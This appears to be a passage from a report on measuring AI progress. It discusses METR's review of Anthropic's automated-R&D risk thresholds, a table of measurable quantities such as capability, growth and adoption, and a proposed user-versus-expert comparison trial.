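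Even people who see the private evidence can disagree about it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if experts can't agree whether it has been crossed, which is a good reason to tie thresholds to things that anyone with access can count.

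AI labs currently decide what outsiders may measure. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. OpenAI says the law should require companies, itself included, to publish their progress toward *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that improves AI. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist has also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

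### What can be measured today

| Quantity | Available measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (*C*) | Test scores with good scaffolds and large token budgets | Shows only the least a model can do, and leading tests often become too easy within two years |
| Growth of capability (*g*) | Changes in combined test scores | METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace |
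| Use by companies (*U*) | Census Bureau surveys | Count even slight use, and not results |
| Use inside laboratories | Agents' running time and cost, and experiments per researcher | Laboratories choose what to publish |
| Use by attackers | Banned accounts and reported attacks | Miss whatever nobody detects |
| Speed of catching up (*r*) | Time from the first user's success to typical users' success | Very few cases have reliable dates |

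Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. News reports can make estimates of AI progress look broader than they are. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to other work.

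The gap between what AI models can do and what people use them for is the hardest quantity to measure, because test scores and user counts have no common unit. A more direct method would give ordinary users and an expert team the same model, budget and task, and compare their results. METR's pilot with the model-training script showed that a fixed task can reveal differences between models, and a similar trial could compare users. If researchers repeated the trial every few months with nurses, programmers or security staff, a widening difference from the experts would mean that unused capability was growing. A sudden narrowing would be the first direct sign that people were catching up.
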